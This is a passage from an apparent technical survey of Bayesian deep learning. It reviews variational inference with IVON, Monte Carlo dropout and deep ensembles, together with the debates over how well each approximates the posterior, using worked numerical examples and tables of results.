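Another complaint about variational training is its tendency to switch off hidden units, which Brian Trippe and Richard Turner named over-pruning in 2017. The KL penalties above explain it. If a unit has 100 incoming weights with a penalty of 0.44 nats each, using it adds about 44 nats. Training can instead pin its outgoing weight near zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, which adds 4.1 nats, and let the incoming weights return to the prior, where their penalty is zero. Using the unit is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the expected log-likelihood by about 40 nats. Hinton and van Camp's useless solution is an extreme case. Phasing in the penalty gradually helps, and many later implementations never apply it in full, which is a form of cooling the posterior.

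Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal replied in 2020 that depth can make up for treating the weights as independent. In a network with several layers, the function depends on products of weights, and products that share a factor can be correlated even when the weights are independent. For example, if a has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, b₁ and b₂ each have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and all three are independent, then ab₁ and ab₂ have a correlation of 0.95. They argued that a deep mean-field network can therefore represent rich distributions over functions, and that correlations between weights matter less as depth increases.

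Foong and colleagues had themselves proved that mean-field networks with two or more hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance function arbitrarily closely, but the deep networks they trained were still overconfident between clusters of data. Both sides therefore agree that suitable mean-field distributions exist in deep networks, but disagree about whether maximising the bound finds them.

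### IVON on ImageNet and GPT-2

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It set out to refute a view held by many researchers by the early 2020s that variational training had to sacrifice accuracy to gain uncertainty estimates. IVON maximises the same mean-field bound as Bayes by Backprop, but it sets each variance from an estimate of the loss's curvature instead of following the gradient for σ directly.

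To estimate the curvature, IVON needs only the gradient at a randomly drawn w, which it multiplies by (w − μ)/σ² and adds to a running average. In the one-weight model, the gradient of the error term is −2 at w = 1 and −6 at w = 0. Multiplying these by 2 and −2 gives −4 and 12, which average 4, the exact curvature. Adding the prior's precision of 1 gives a variance of 1/5, as in the exact posterior. Because a single estimate can be negative, like −4, IVON keeps the running average positive with a correction that Wu Lin and colleagues published in 2020. It also uses the curvature to scale the step for each mean. An earlier optimiser of this type, VOGN, was used to train networks on ImageNet in 2019, with about twice the usual computation. IVON needs little more computation than AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.

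The table compares IVON with AdamW and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on ImageNet, which contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection. The third row shows results using only the means of the weights, and the fourth shows results from averaging the predictions of 64 networks drawn from q.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
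|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 | 64.1% | 0.278 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 | 74.5% | 0.113 |
| IVON, means only | 77.3% | 0.035 | 74.5% | 0.152 |
| IVON, 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.022 | 75.1% | 0.021 |

Nearly all of the accuracy gain on ImageNet appears without any averaging, so it comes from how IVON trains. The better calibration comes mostly from averaging. On CIFAR-100, the means alone were worse calibrated than the SGD network, and averaging cut their calibration error by a factor of seven. Training takes hardly more compute than usual, but a prediction with 64 draws requires 64 passes through the network.

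Shen and colleagues also trained three language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per token, where lower is better. IVON reached 17.9 against AdamW's 18.1 with 125 million weights, 14.1 against 14.5 with 355 million, and 12.6 against 13.0 with 773 million. Averaging over more than eight draws of the weights lowered perplexity further. They took AdamW's settings from earlier work but tuned IVON's on a smaller model, which may account for part of these small differences. Perplexity also does not show whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. Still, the runs show that mean-field training at this scale need not reduce accuracy.

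The best evidence on how close these approximations come to the true posterior is a 2021 competition that scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a very long sampling run on hundreds of processors. The entry that won both tracks used an early version of IVON and combined five separately trained Gaussians. Combining them helps because a single Gaussian misses the disagreement between separate peaks of the posterior. On CIFAR-10, a single IVON run had an NLL of 0.219, worse than the 0.198 of five ordinary networks averaged together. Five IVON runs reached 0.179, although their calibration error was 0.029, against 0.014 for the five ordinary networks.

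IVON also addressed some of the older criticism, showing visibly wider uncertainty between clusters of data in a small regression example. It works poorly with batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales activations using each batch's statistics. Other researchers have since used it to train low-rank adapters for language models.

### Too much variance where the data lie

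*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear regression, mean-field inference is on average underconfident about inputs like those it was trained on, although it is usually criticized for overconfidence. In the two-weight example, mean-field inference gives the sum of the weights, which the readings measured, a variance of 0.2, nearly twice the exact 0.105. If future inputs resemble past ones, predictions depend on this sum, so the error in the variance of the difference between the weights doesn't affect them.

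The proof starts from the exact posterior, a Gaussian with precision matrix A. The best mean-field Gaussian has the same mean and gives weight i the variance 1/Aᵢᵢ. The ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance, averaged over the posterior's principal directions, is always 1. Overconfidence in one direction therefore requires underconfidence in another. In the example, the ratio is 0.1 for the difference and 1.9 for the sum.

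If all weights have the same prior variance 1/α, the posterior is narrowest in the direction where the training inputs vary most, and there the ratio is at least 1. For N training inputs, k weights and noise variance 1/β, the predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is

(k − αV)/(βN)

where V is the sum of the variances of the individual weights. The formula holds for both the exact and the mean-field posterior. Mean-field inference makes V smaller, so it subtracts less and ends with a larger predictive variance. In the example, V is 1.05 for the exact posterior and 0.2 for the approximation, which gives (2 − 1.05)/9 = 0.105 and (2 − 0.2)/9 = 0.2.

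The excess can become extreme when a model has many weights and the data vary in few directions. If the same information from the nine readings is spread evenly over 1,024 weights, the exact posterior reduces the variance for an input of length 1 in the measured direction to 5% of its prior value, while the mean-field posterior reduces it only to 98%. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field reduction vanishes as the number of weights grows, provided the lengths of the inputs stay bounded. If every added weight instead adds an input feature of the same size, the mean-field variance settles below the prior's, but its ratio to the exact variance still grows without limit.

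The theorem assumes a model that is linear in its weights, Gaussian noise of known size and equal prior variances. It concerns the average over training inputs, so it need not hold for each input. The inputs may be fixed nonlinear features of the raw data, and the pattern held on standard regression tasks with 500 such features. Shrinking all the mean-field variances brought predictions closer to the exact ones on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, matching the exact predictions took less shrinking and often required increasing the variances instead.

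The evidence for neural networks is weaker. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks with IVON on the same sine-curve data, and the one with layers of 512 units had much wider error bars than the one with layers of 16. They did not compare either network with an exact posterior. In 2022, Beau Coker and colleagues proved that the predictions of certain mean-field networks return to the prior as the networks get wider, which is consistent with this result. IVON's low calibration errors do not contradict these findings, because an approximation can be well calibrated and still differ from the posterior it approximates.

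### Low-rank and score-based families

If independence causes errors in both directions, one remedy is a family that allows correlated weights. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each m × n weight matrix as a product ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns, and apply Bayes by Backprop to the entries of A and B. The entries are independent, but weights computed from shared entries are correlated, as in Farquhar's argument about depth. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with r = 15, training adjusts 60,000 numbers instead of the 2 million needed to give every weight its own mean and variance.

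The restriction gives zero probability to any matrix that the product cannot form. Toure and Stephens bound the resulting loss of accuracy by the part of the best full matrix that a rank-r matrix leaves out, so the method suits layers where that part is small. In their experiments, which included transformers, the method detected unfamiliar inputs substantially better than mean-field networks did and often improved calibration. It used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks, which is six to seven times fewer than one ordinary network. The ensembles could still have a better likelihood on familiar data.

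*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) changes the variational objective rather than the family of approximating distributions. Maximising the bound tends to concentrate q on one peak of the posterior. Kim's method instead matches scores, the gradients of the log probability with respect to the weights, which do not involve the unknown evidence. In each round, it draws weights from the current q and adjusts q so that its scores at those weights move towards the posterior's while staying close to their previous values. It works with small batches of data and ran on vision transformers, which earlier score-matching methods could not handle.

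Kim proves that q converges to the posterior if every round is solved exactly and the family is rich enough, and calls both assumptions ideal. A Gaussian family is rich enough when the posterior is itself Gaussian, but a network's posterior is not. The large-network experiments mainly measured the evidence lower bound, and a good score on it does not establish that the method covers more peaks or gives better-calibrated predictions.

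## Monte Carlo dropout, from 2015

Bayes by Backprop trains two numbers for every weight, a mean and a spread, and needs its own training procedure. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that the many existing networks trained with dropout, a common technique, were already variational approximations. Monte Carlo dropout estimates such a network's uncertainty by leaving dropout on, running the network several times on the same input and measuring how much the outputs vary.

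### Dropout as a variational approximation

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting. At each training step, dropout sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with probability r, the dropout rate. A unit therefore can't depend on any particular other unit, which may be missing at the next step. For prediction, practitioners usually switch dropout off and multiply the weights by 1 − r, which keeps the signals at the average size they had in training.

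Gal and Ghahramani treat the random zeros as draws from a distribution over the weights. Let M be the trained weight matrix between two layers. Dropping a unit removes the column of M that carries its output, so the random weights are

W = M diag(z₁, …, z_K), where each zⱼ is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise

This is the approximating distribution q, and for a given r its only adjustable parameters are the entries of M. The evidence lower bound includes the expected log-likelihood under q, which an ordinary dropout step estimates without bias by drawing one random mask per training case. The other term, the divergence of q from a Gaussian prior of precision α, is approximately a penalty of (1 − r)α/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M.

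With N training cases and noise precision β, dividing the negative bound by Nβ gives the usual dropout loss, half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights, provided that

λ = (1 − r)α / (2Nβ)

With r = 0, this is the weight decay of MacKay's MAP estimate. The formula also gives the noise level that a training set-up implies. For 1,000 cases, a dropout rate of 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and α = 1, β is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the noise variance is 0.22.

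To make a prediction, one runs T passes with a fresh mask each time. The prediction is the mean of the outputs, and the predictive variance is the variance of the outputs plus the noise variance, 1/β. Suppose five passes give 2.1, 1.8, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5. Their mean is 2.0 and their variance is 0.13. Adding the noise variance of 0.22 gives a predictive variance of 0.35, or a standard deviation of 0.6. For a classifier, one averages the class probabilities from the passes.

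### The first experiments

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and extended the predictions past the end of the data. None of the networks continued the yearly cycle. With dropout off, the network produced a clearly wrong value with no indication that it was unreliable. With dropout on, the error bars grew with distance from the data for a network of rectified linear units but stayed bounded for a tanh network, because tanh units level off for large inputs.

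In a second test, they gradually rotated an image of the digit 1. The classifier called it a 1, then a 5, then a 7. Near the rotations it called a 5, the probabilities from 100 passes varied so widely that they considered the answer unusable without a human label.

On ten regression data sets, Monte Carlo dropout had a better likelihood than both Graves's variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. The spread between passes explains only part of this improvement. On the Boston Housing data, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.90 for Graves's method, 2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and 2.46 for dropout. Repeating the experiment with a dropout rate of zero, which leaves no uncertainty in the weights, gave 2.59. About 70% of the improvement over Graves's method therefore came without dropout, from training the network well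 and tuning its noise level on validation data.

They also trained an agent to collect rewards in a simple simulated world. It used one random dropout pass for each decision and reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by making occasional random moves. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because its choices were still random.

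### Noise and ignorance in images

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, combined Monte Carlo dropout with a network that predicts its own noise level. For each pixel, the network outputs a value ŷ and a log variance s, and training minimises

½ e^(−s) (y − ŷ)² + ½ s

A larger predicted variance reduces the first term, most of all where errors are large, but increases the second term everywhere. If the squared error is 4, the loss is 2.0 for a predicted variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. The network thus learns how noisy each pixel is without noise labels. In their experiments, Kendall and Gal used a version of this loss with absolute errors, which worked better. The variance of ŷ across passes is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average predicted variance is the aleatoric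 part.

To check that the two parts behave as their names suggest, they trained on a quarter, half or all of the 400 training photographs in Make3D, which come with measured depths. They tested on other Make3D photographs or on indoor scenes from another collection, NYUv2.

| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.51 | 7.73 |
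| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.52 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.49 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.39 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.46 | 4.87 |

Epistemic variance fell as the training data grew and rose on unfamiliar scenes, while aleatoric variance hardly changed. The separation was less clean in a second task, labelling each pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. When a network trained on CamVid street scenes was tested on indoor images, its epistemic score rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric score also more than doubled. Models with only one kind of uncertainty ranked pixels by reliability about equally well, whichever kind they used, which suggests that each partly makes up for the absence of the other.

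The effect on accuracy was small. The standard score for this kind of labelling is the overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area. On CamVid it was 67.1% for the plain network, 67.4% with aleatoric uncertainty, 67.2% with epistemic uncertainty and 67.5% with both. One pass took 150 milliseconds, and the 50 passes used to estimate epistemic uncertainty often made prediction 50 times slower, or about 7.5 seconds per image. Kendall and Gal concluded that epistemic uncertainty matters most for small data sets and for safety-critical uses, where a system must recognise situations unlike its training data. They left a real-time version to future work.

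### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the dropout distribution stays the same when the whole data set is duplicated, provided the dropout rate and the weight-decay coefficient are fixed. Under those conditions, an agent that relies on this distribution is as uncertain after seeing the same data a thousand times as after seeing it once. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it doesn't apply if the weight-decay coefficient follows Gal and Ghahramani's formula, which makes it shrink as the number of data points grows.

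A model with a single weight shows that the escape does not work. Suppose the output is wx, the prior precision and noise precision are both 1, and N readings at x = 1 average 2. The exact posterior for w has mean 2N/(N + 1) and standard deviation 1/√(N + 1). Under dropout w is mz, and minimising the dropout loss with the correct λ gives

m = 2N/(N + 1)

which equals the exact posterior mean. The standard deviation across passes is m√(r(1 − r)), or 0.4m for a dropout rate of 0.2. For 1, 10 and 100 readings it is 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79, while the exact values are 0.71, 0.30 and 0.10. The dropout spread grows as the data accumulate, because less weight decay allows a larger m.

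Kendall and Gal's results on Make3D seem to contradict this, since they kept the dropout rate at 0.2 and the epistemic variance still fell from 7.73 to 2.78 as the data quadrupled. The expected squared error under dropout equals the squared error of the average output plus the variance across passes, so training penalises the spread at the training inputs. A large network, unlike a single weight, can reduce that spread by dividing the same computation among many units. If 100 equal weights replace the single one, the spread settles near 0.10 instead of 0.80. Further readings don't shrink it below that level, so its final size depends on the architecture and the dropout rate. The spread can fall with more data, as it did on Make3D, but dropout doesn't ensure that it falls at the rate Bayes' rule requires.

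Reinforcement learning is a hard test of uncertainty estimates, because an agent has to explore while it has little information and stop exploring once it has enough. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) tested an agent with a dropout rate of 0.5 on four Atari games. The dropout agent did worse than the same agent with ordinary random exploration, and sometimes worse than random play. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, its average never rose above −17.

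### Learned dropout rates

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, concede that a fixed rate is a defect and thank Osband for the discussions that led to their work. They instead learn the rate r by maximising the same variational bound. When r can change, the divergence from the prior includes an extra term, −K[−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)] for a layer with K inputs. This entropy term pulls the rate towards 0.5, while the data pull it towards zero, more strongly as N grows.

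Gradient methods can't adjust r through a mask of zeros and ones, so Gal and colleagues replace the mask with a smooth substitute called the Concrete distribution. For a uniform random number u, the degree to which a unit drops out is

sigmoid( [ln(r/(1 − r)) + ln(u/(1 − u))] / t )

With r = 0.2 and t = 0.1, u = 0.9 gives 0.9997 and u = 0.5 gives about 0.000001. Nearly all units are therefore either on or off, but the formula is still differentiable with respect to r.

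On data from a noisy straight line, the dropout rates learned by concrete dropout fell from about 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell with them. On CamVid, the method scored 67.4%, compared with 67.2% for a hand-tuned rate, and was better calibrated. It also matched the reward of a fixed rate in balancing a pendulum on a cart, and its uncertainty shrank as the agent gathered experience. Results were weaker on nine small regression data sets, where four methods were ranked by likelihood. Concrete dropout's average rank was 2.44 at best, compared with 2.56 for hand-tuned dropout and 1.44 for a deep Gaussian process.

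Learning the rate makes the spread respond to data, but not necessarily by the right amount. In the one-weight model, the bound is highest at

r = 1/(1 + exp(2N²/(N + 1)))

With two readings, the learned dropout rate is 0.065 and the spread is 0.33, compared with 0.58 under exact inference. With ten readings, the spread is 0.0002, compared with 0.30. The fixed rate left the model far too uncertain, while the learned rate makes it almost certain after ten noisy readings. The straight-line experiment shows that real networks behave less abruptly, but this example supports the caveat from Osband and colleagues that concrete dropout has no guarantee on its error relative to exact inference.

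### The prior and the objective

Two further criticisms came from the same circle of researchers. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) examined a variant by Diederik Kingma and colleagues that multiplies units by Gaussian noise instead of zeros and ones. Its prior is proportional to 1/|w|, which has infinite total probability near zero. If the likelihood is positive at w = 0, as it is for standard networks, the total is still infinite after multiplying the prior by the likelihood, so there is no proper posterior to approximate. The method can still work as a penalty on the weights, but its uncertainty has no Bayesian meaning. This objection does not apply to Gal and Ghahramani's version, which has a Gaussian prior.

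Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani raised another objection a year later, in *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018), and this one does apply to dropout. They point out that dropout concentrates all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, whereas a Gaussian prior gives any single setting a probability of zero. The divergence between the two distributions is therefore undefined, and so is the bound that dropout supposedly maximises.

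Gal and Ghahramani had replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian. The divergence is then finite, but each tenfold narrowing adds 2.3 nats per weight, without limit. Hron and colleagues prove that this growing amount does not depend on M, so one can subtract it and get a well-defined objective with the same gradients. The training procedure therefore remains valid, but the new objective is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence, so one cannot safely use it to choose the prior as MacKay did. They suggest that this is one reason people usually have to tune dropout's prior on validation data.

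### Point masses

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is not Bayesian. They fitted a regression model with ten weights whose exact posterior is a single Gaussian. Dropout replaced this posterior with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate points, none of them at the true weights, so it gave the true model zero probability. Its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a mean-field Gaussian and 0.8 for a Gaussian that included all correlations between weights.

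Giving the true weights zero probability is not a serious fault in itself, because any finite sample from a perfect HMC run also misses them and its average predictions are still accurate. The locations of the points are more concerning. HMC places them where the posterior is high. Dropout has one adjustable vector, and every other point is a copy of it with some entries set to zero, regardless of how well those settings fit the data. The user determines the points' probabilities by choosing the dropout rate. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another reading, in which dropout adds a prior belief that many weights are zero, finds a single best value for the weights and then draws the zeros from that prior without updating it. On this reading, the variation between passes comes mostly from an assumption rather than from the data.

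### Recent comparisons and continued use

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) compared the method with a Gaussian process and with a small Bayesian network sampled by a form of HMC. They fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. The error bars of both reference methods widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's error bars stayed about equally wide everywhere, and a two-dimensional test gave the same result. This conflicts with the widening on the carbon dioxide data and with the claim that dropout approximates a deep Gaussian process. The networks were small and all used a dropout rate of 0.15, so the result may not hold for other networks or dropout rates. When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks from several random starts, the error bars widened in the gap because the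 networks disagreed there.

Deep ensembles, too, measure disagreement between separately trained networks. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard and place Monte Carlo dropout among the methods that do not explore several peaks of the posterior. Their assessment agrees with the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues under distribution shift. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found that on ImageNet an ordinary single network was highly competitive at identifying its own likely errors, and it needs only one pass where Monte Carlo dropout needs many. A deep ensemble clearly beat the single network at detecting images very unlike the training data.

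Monte Carlo dropout remains popular because it is convenient. It needs only one trained network, and training doesn't have to change if that network already used dropout. The passes can run in parallel where memory allows. The method became widely used in medical imaging, including for deciding which cases to refer to a doctor, and astronomers still adopt it. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the variance across passes as the epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes the method as easy to implement and requiring little computation. That paper tests a range of dropout rates and uses 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy. However, the rate also sets the width of the error bars, and the most accurate rate does not necessarily give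 the right width.

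## Deep ensembles and whether they are Bayesian, from 2016

Djupskås and colleagues got dropout's error bars to widen between clusters of data only by combining networks from several random starts. A deep ensemble relies on the random starts alone, training the same network several times from different initial weights and averaging the predictions. MacKay's committees of 1993 were similar, but Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned the practice into a general method for estimating uncertainty. They called it non-Bayesian, and researchers have argued about that label ever since.

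### The recipe

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as the negative log-likelihood.
2. Train M networks on the whole data set, each from its own random weights and with the data in its own random order. Five is the recommended default.
3. Average the predicted probabilities, giving each network equal weight.

Classifiers are usually trained on the negative log-likelihood already, so their training doesn't change. For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every input and minimises essentially the same loss that Kendall and Gal paired with dropout a year later.

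Deep ensembles can also use adversarial training, which shifts each input by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the altered copy with the original target. This smooths the predictions near the data. It helped on MNIST at every ensemble size. On photographs of house numbers, it helped slightly with a single network, and less as the ensemble grew.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the data. A resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and neural networks usually do better with more data. Resampling made the results worse here, and the random starts made the members different enough without it.

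For regression, the averaged prediction is a mixture of Gaussians with

μ\* = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ

σ\*² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*²

Suppose three members predict means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5. The combined mean is 2 and the combined variance is 0.5 + (1 + 4 + 9)/3 − 4 = 1.17. Of this, 0.5 is the noise variance that each member predicts, and the remaining 0.67 comes from the differences between their means. If all three had predicted a mean of 2, the combined variance would have been 0.5.

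### First results

On the regression tasks that Gal and Ghahramani had used, five-network ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout on likelihood. The ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 2.41 against dropout's 2.46 on Boston Housing, a difference within the margin of error, and 1.38 against 1.99 on a data set on buildings' energy use. However, the ensemble's typical error on the energy data was larger, at 2.09 against 1.66, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute to training for likelihood instead of squared error. The ensemble also predicted a separate noise level for each input, whereas the dropout networks used a single level for all inputs, so some of the gain in likelihood may come from this difference rather than from ensembling.

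Adding networks to the ensemble lowered both the error rate and the negative log-likelihood on ImageNet. A single network misclassified 22.2% of the images and had a negative log-likelihood of 0.96. An ensemble of five reached 19.1% and 0.81, and an ensemble of ten reached 18.7% and 0.79.

In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits received images of letters. Dropout gave near-certain answers for some of the letters, while the ensemble's predictions became less certain as members were added. The members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

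### Seven methods on shifted data

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison on data that differed increasingly from the training set. They tested seven methods: an ordinary network, an ordinary network with temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference that treat only the last layer as uncertain. Temperature scaling divides the network's logits by a constant chosen on held-out data.

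For the main experiments, they distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the expected calibration error across the 80 versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
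|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not given | not given |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

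Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew. Under mild corruption several methods were close, and temperature scaling did better than the ensemble on CIFAR-10, with a lower-quartile calibration error of 0.022 against 0.031. The ensemble did better at the upper quartile, because temperature scaling relies on a constant fitted to clean photographs, which may not suit blurred ones. The ensemble was also the most accurate method under corruption. On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than the ordinary network but had a slightly worse median Brier score, 0.754 against 0.733, while the ensemble scored 0.667.

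Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, although ensembles of up to 50 still improved a little. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks to check whether ensembles do better simply because they have more weights. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption.

The ranking was different on rotated and shifted MNIST digits. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but the best Brier score under heavy shift. It was hard to train on ImageNet and on text, so its success on MNIST was a poor predictor of its performance on larger problems.

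They also trained a text classifier on ten of the 20 Newsgroups discussion forums and tested it on posts from the other ten. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the unfamiliar posts.

The ensemble's lead was less clear in predicting clicks on online advertisements, a test that used 37 million records and simulated shift by replacing category entries at random. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout scored better once more than 60% of the entries were random. The ensemble's median calibration error of 0.100 was no better than the ordinary network's 0.097, and dropout's was lower, at 0.085. Temperature scaling worsened the ordinary network's Brier score.

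In a final test, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA received sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Ensembles again did best, but even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident.

### Why separate starts give different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, asked why random starts work so well. They hypothesized that separately trained networks reach different peaks of the posterior, whereas most scalable Bayesian methods describe the region around one peak.

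They trained image classifiers from several initializations, then sampled more networks around individual solutions using dropout, random directions in weight space, a Gaussian with independent weights, and a Gaussian that kept the main correlations between weights. They fitted both Gaussians to the weights from the last stages of training.

A bad classifier disagrees with a good one just because it makes more errors, so they compared disagreement at equal accuracy. If a ten-class network is right 90% of the time, a copy that drops to 80% accuracy through random changes to its answers disagrees with the original on 11% of cases. A network with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors disagrees on 28%. Networks trained from separate starts came much closer to the level expected from unrelated errors than any of the networks sampled around one solution, and the gap widened on harder data sets and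 with stronger networks.

The same pattern held for unfamiliar inputs. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown images of house numbers, the average divergence between the predictions of five networks was 0.384 for networks trained from separate starts, 0.155 for random directions, 0.087 for the correlated Gaussian and 0.034 for the independent one. These differences help explain the results of Ovadia and colleagues, because averaging can't correct overconfidence if all the networks are confident in the same wrong answer.

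Distance in weight space is a poor guide to how much predictions differ. Some samples lay far from the solution they started from but made nearly the same predictions. A curved path of low loss can connect two separately trained networks, but the predictions change along it. Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the order of the data separately. Both contributed to the differences in predictions, but the starting weights mattered more.

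The experiments compared ensembles mainly with simple local approximations. One exception was cyclical stochastic-gradient MCMC, a sampler that repeatedly raises its step size to escape a peak. It did well, but training from separate starts gave more varied functions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Sampling around each member of an ensemble improved the results further, so variation within a peak is useful too.

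### The case for calling them Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called deep ensembles non-Bayesian both because the method has no explicit posterior and because it combines models. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and includes others only because the data have not yet identified it. An ensemble can represent functions that no single member can, which could be an advantage under misspecification, when no setting is correct.

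Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reply that the distinction applies to ensembles designed to enlarge the set of available functions. A deep ensemble instead retrains one architecture, finding a MAP or maximum-likelihood solution each time. They argue that as data accumulate and the posterior concentrates on one explanation, the ensemble members will also converge on it.

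Their main argument is that users need the posterior predictive, an integral that can be estimated well without random draws from the posterior. Two weight settings that compute nearly the same function are largely redundant in the average, however probable both are. A few networks at different peaks may therefore give a better estimate than hundreds of draws around a single peak.

They tested this on a small regression problem where 200 HMC chains gave a nearly exact Bayesian answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than mean-field variational inference, which was far too confident between clusters of data. Adding networks to the ensemble kept reducing the error, but adding draws from the variational approximation hardly changed it. A method labelled non-Bayesian can therefore approximate the Bayesian answer better than an explicitly Bayesian method does. This was a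 single toy problem, though later work compared ensembles with long HMC runs on image networks.

Wilson and Izmailov also proposed MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each ensemble member and draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. With the same training time, it clearly beat plain ensembles on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but each prediction took more computation. A version that used only the centre of each Gaussian also beat plain ensembles, with no extra computation, so part of the improvement came from better individual networks.

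### The weight of each peak

An ensemble can find the right peaks of the posterior but weight them incorrectly. Suppose the posterior puts 90% of its probability around a peak where the network predicts 0.98 for some class, and 10% around a peak where it predicts 0.27. The posterior predictive probability for that class is 0.91. If random starts lead to each peak equally often, the ensemble's prediction approaches 0.63 as members are added, so a larger ensemble will not correct the error.

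Veit Wild and colleagues described the general case in 2023, in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. With an unlimited number of members, an ensemble trained by plain gradient descent is a set of points at the local minima of the loss. Each point is weighted by the share of starting positions that lead to it, which generally differs from the posterior probability around it. The points also omit the width of each posterior peak. A plain ensemble therefore does not converge to the posterior, although its predictions may still be close to the posterior predictive.

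Exact agreement is possible in some cases, such as the infinitely wide network whose training changes only the output weights. In a 2026 paper also titled *Position*, Emanuel Sommer and David Rügamer conclude that plain ensembles validly approximate the posterior only in special cases. They cite Wild's paper and Rügamer's *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026).

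### Anchored and repulsive ensembles

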